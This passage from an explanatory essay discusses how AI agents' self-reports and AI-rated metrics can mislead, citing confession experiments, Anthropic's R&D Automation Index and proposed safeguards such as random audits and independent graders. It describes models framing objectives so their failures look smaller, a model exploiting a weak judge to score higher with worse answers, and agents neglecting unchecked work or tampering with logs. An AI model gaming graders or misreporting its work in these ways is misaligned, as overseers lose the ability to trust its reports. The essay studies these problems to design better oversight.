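The method also leaves the presenter some discretion. The model draws up the list of objectives, so it chooses how many objectives its failures are counted against. The published part of the letter example covers two objectives, and the model failed one. If it had divided the easy objective into five, it could have reported one failure in six, and the list would still have been complete. The experiment tested whether models admit to breaking instructions, which is not quite the same as testing whether they avoid statements that are true but misleading. It would test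 both only if the model listed "don't mislead the reader" among its implicit instructions.

The protection from penalties applies during training. A company that later used confessions to decide which models to withdraw could end up favouring models that confess less.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

AI ratings already feed into a published figure about AI work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, for which the company's own models rated how much of its AI research and development was done by AI. The categories come from an outside source, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides such research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI can automate it.

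Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. In August, Anthropic placed 26% of its work at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. It placed more than 90% at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

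The headline figure therefore depends on where the raters draw the line between "large parts" and "most" of a task, and between close direction and supervision. More than 64% of the work was at level 3. If the raters had moved a tenth of that up one level, the headline figure would have been about 32%. It isn't obvious which way any bias would run, because a high figure may impress customers and investors but also worry regulators. An index that tracks change also needs consistent raters, since a newer model might apply "most of a task" more loosely than an older one.

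Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so the raters did not have to rely only on agents' descriptions of their own success. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Independent evaluators were not yet monitoring measures like this one, but Anthropic planned to let them do so from inside the company, with access to its systems and data.

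In November, METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is consistent with a rising index, but it doesn't show that the models put each piece of work at the right level.

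The same set of measurements shows how a definition can make a presenter's results look worse. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, explains that when computing served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Counting it as safety work would have given a higher figure.

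### Which safeguards would help?

Some of the obvious safeguards are already in use, and OpenAI's experiment included versions of two of them. There is still little evidence that any of these safeguards makes an AI system's reports less misleading.

A template author with no stake in the results, someone other than the agent or its developer, could have rejected the proposal to count steps. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI. This shows that a company will accept an outsider's scale, but not that the scale is right. Epoch AI based its list of tasks on a literature review and brainstorming, calls it a first version and asks readers to point out errors. An independent author also can't control how the company applies the definitions.

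A separate grader applying the definitions would set the first three rows of the invented example at 80. People can grade only a small sample. Mint reports that automated monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The grader will therefore usually be another AI system, which the agent may learn to exploit. The model graded by OpenAI's weak judge learned to get better scores for worse answers. A grader needs to be good enough to notice such exploitation, and the company should occasionally check its verdicts against a stronger grader's.

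Software can count the requests received, attempted and declined from logs, without relying on the agent's own report. These counts would expose the 100 declined requests and the 1,000 invented ones, as long as the agent can't edit the logs. Anthropic's monitoring counts work this way. Every agent action on its most-used internal platform passes through an automatic check, and of more than a billion decisions in August, the check blocked about one in 47,000.

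Even a figure from a log needs to be reported with the total it was drawn from. More than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month can sound negligible when reported as "one in 47,000." Logs are also better at recording what happened than how good the result was. A log may show that a program ran without errors even though the customer finds that it does the wrong thing.

If an agent knows which five items the form covers, it can neglect everything else. The company could instead write 50 possible questions and draw five at random each month, after the agent has finished its work. Each question would have a 10% chance of appearing in a given month and about a 72% chance of appearing at least once in a year, so the agent would do best to perform well on all 50. It could still neglect anything outside the list, and random selection would not fix a vague definition of failure.

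This remains a proposal, but a small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a related idea. In their other design, the *counterfactual Oracle*, people usually see the answer and the system gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an automated judge hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. The reward is *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the accuracy score. The system gains nothing by influencing readers, because it can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

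Researchers trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published. This shows that scoring occasional, randomly chosen cases is enough to teach a network to predict profits accurately when its predictions stay hidden. But this network was far too simple to look for loopholes. A supervisor could use the same method by choosing completed tasks at random, having somebody check them thoroughly, and rewarding the agent only for how accurately it had reported on those tasks.

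The form could include a required field for anything not covered above that would change a supervisor's view of the month's work. The deleted customer records would belong there. The nearest tested version is the confession's list of uncertainties and judgement calls, but the 4.4% figure covers missed violations, not how complete that list was. The agent would also decide what is relevant. A supervisor could check its choices against incidents that customers or monitoring software report later, and treat a serious omission as a failure in its own right.

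Human evaluators already disclose omissions in a similar way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as necessary to avoid helping others go faster. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know how much is missing because METR had secured the right to tell them. An AI agent that fills in its own omissions field, by contrast, would be reporting on what it had itself left out.
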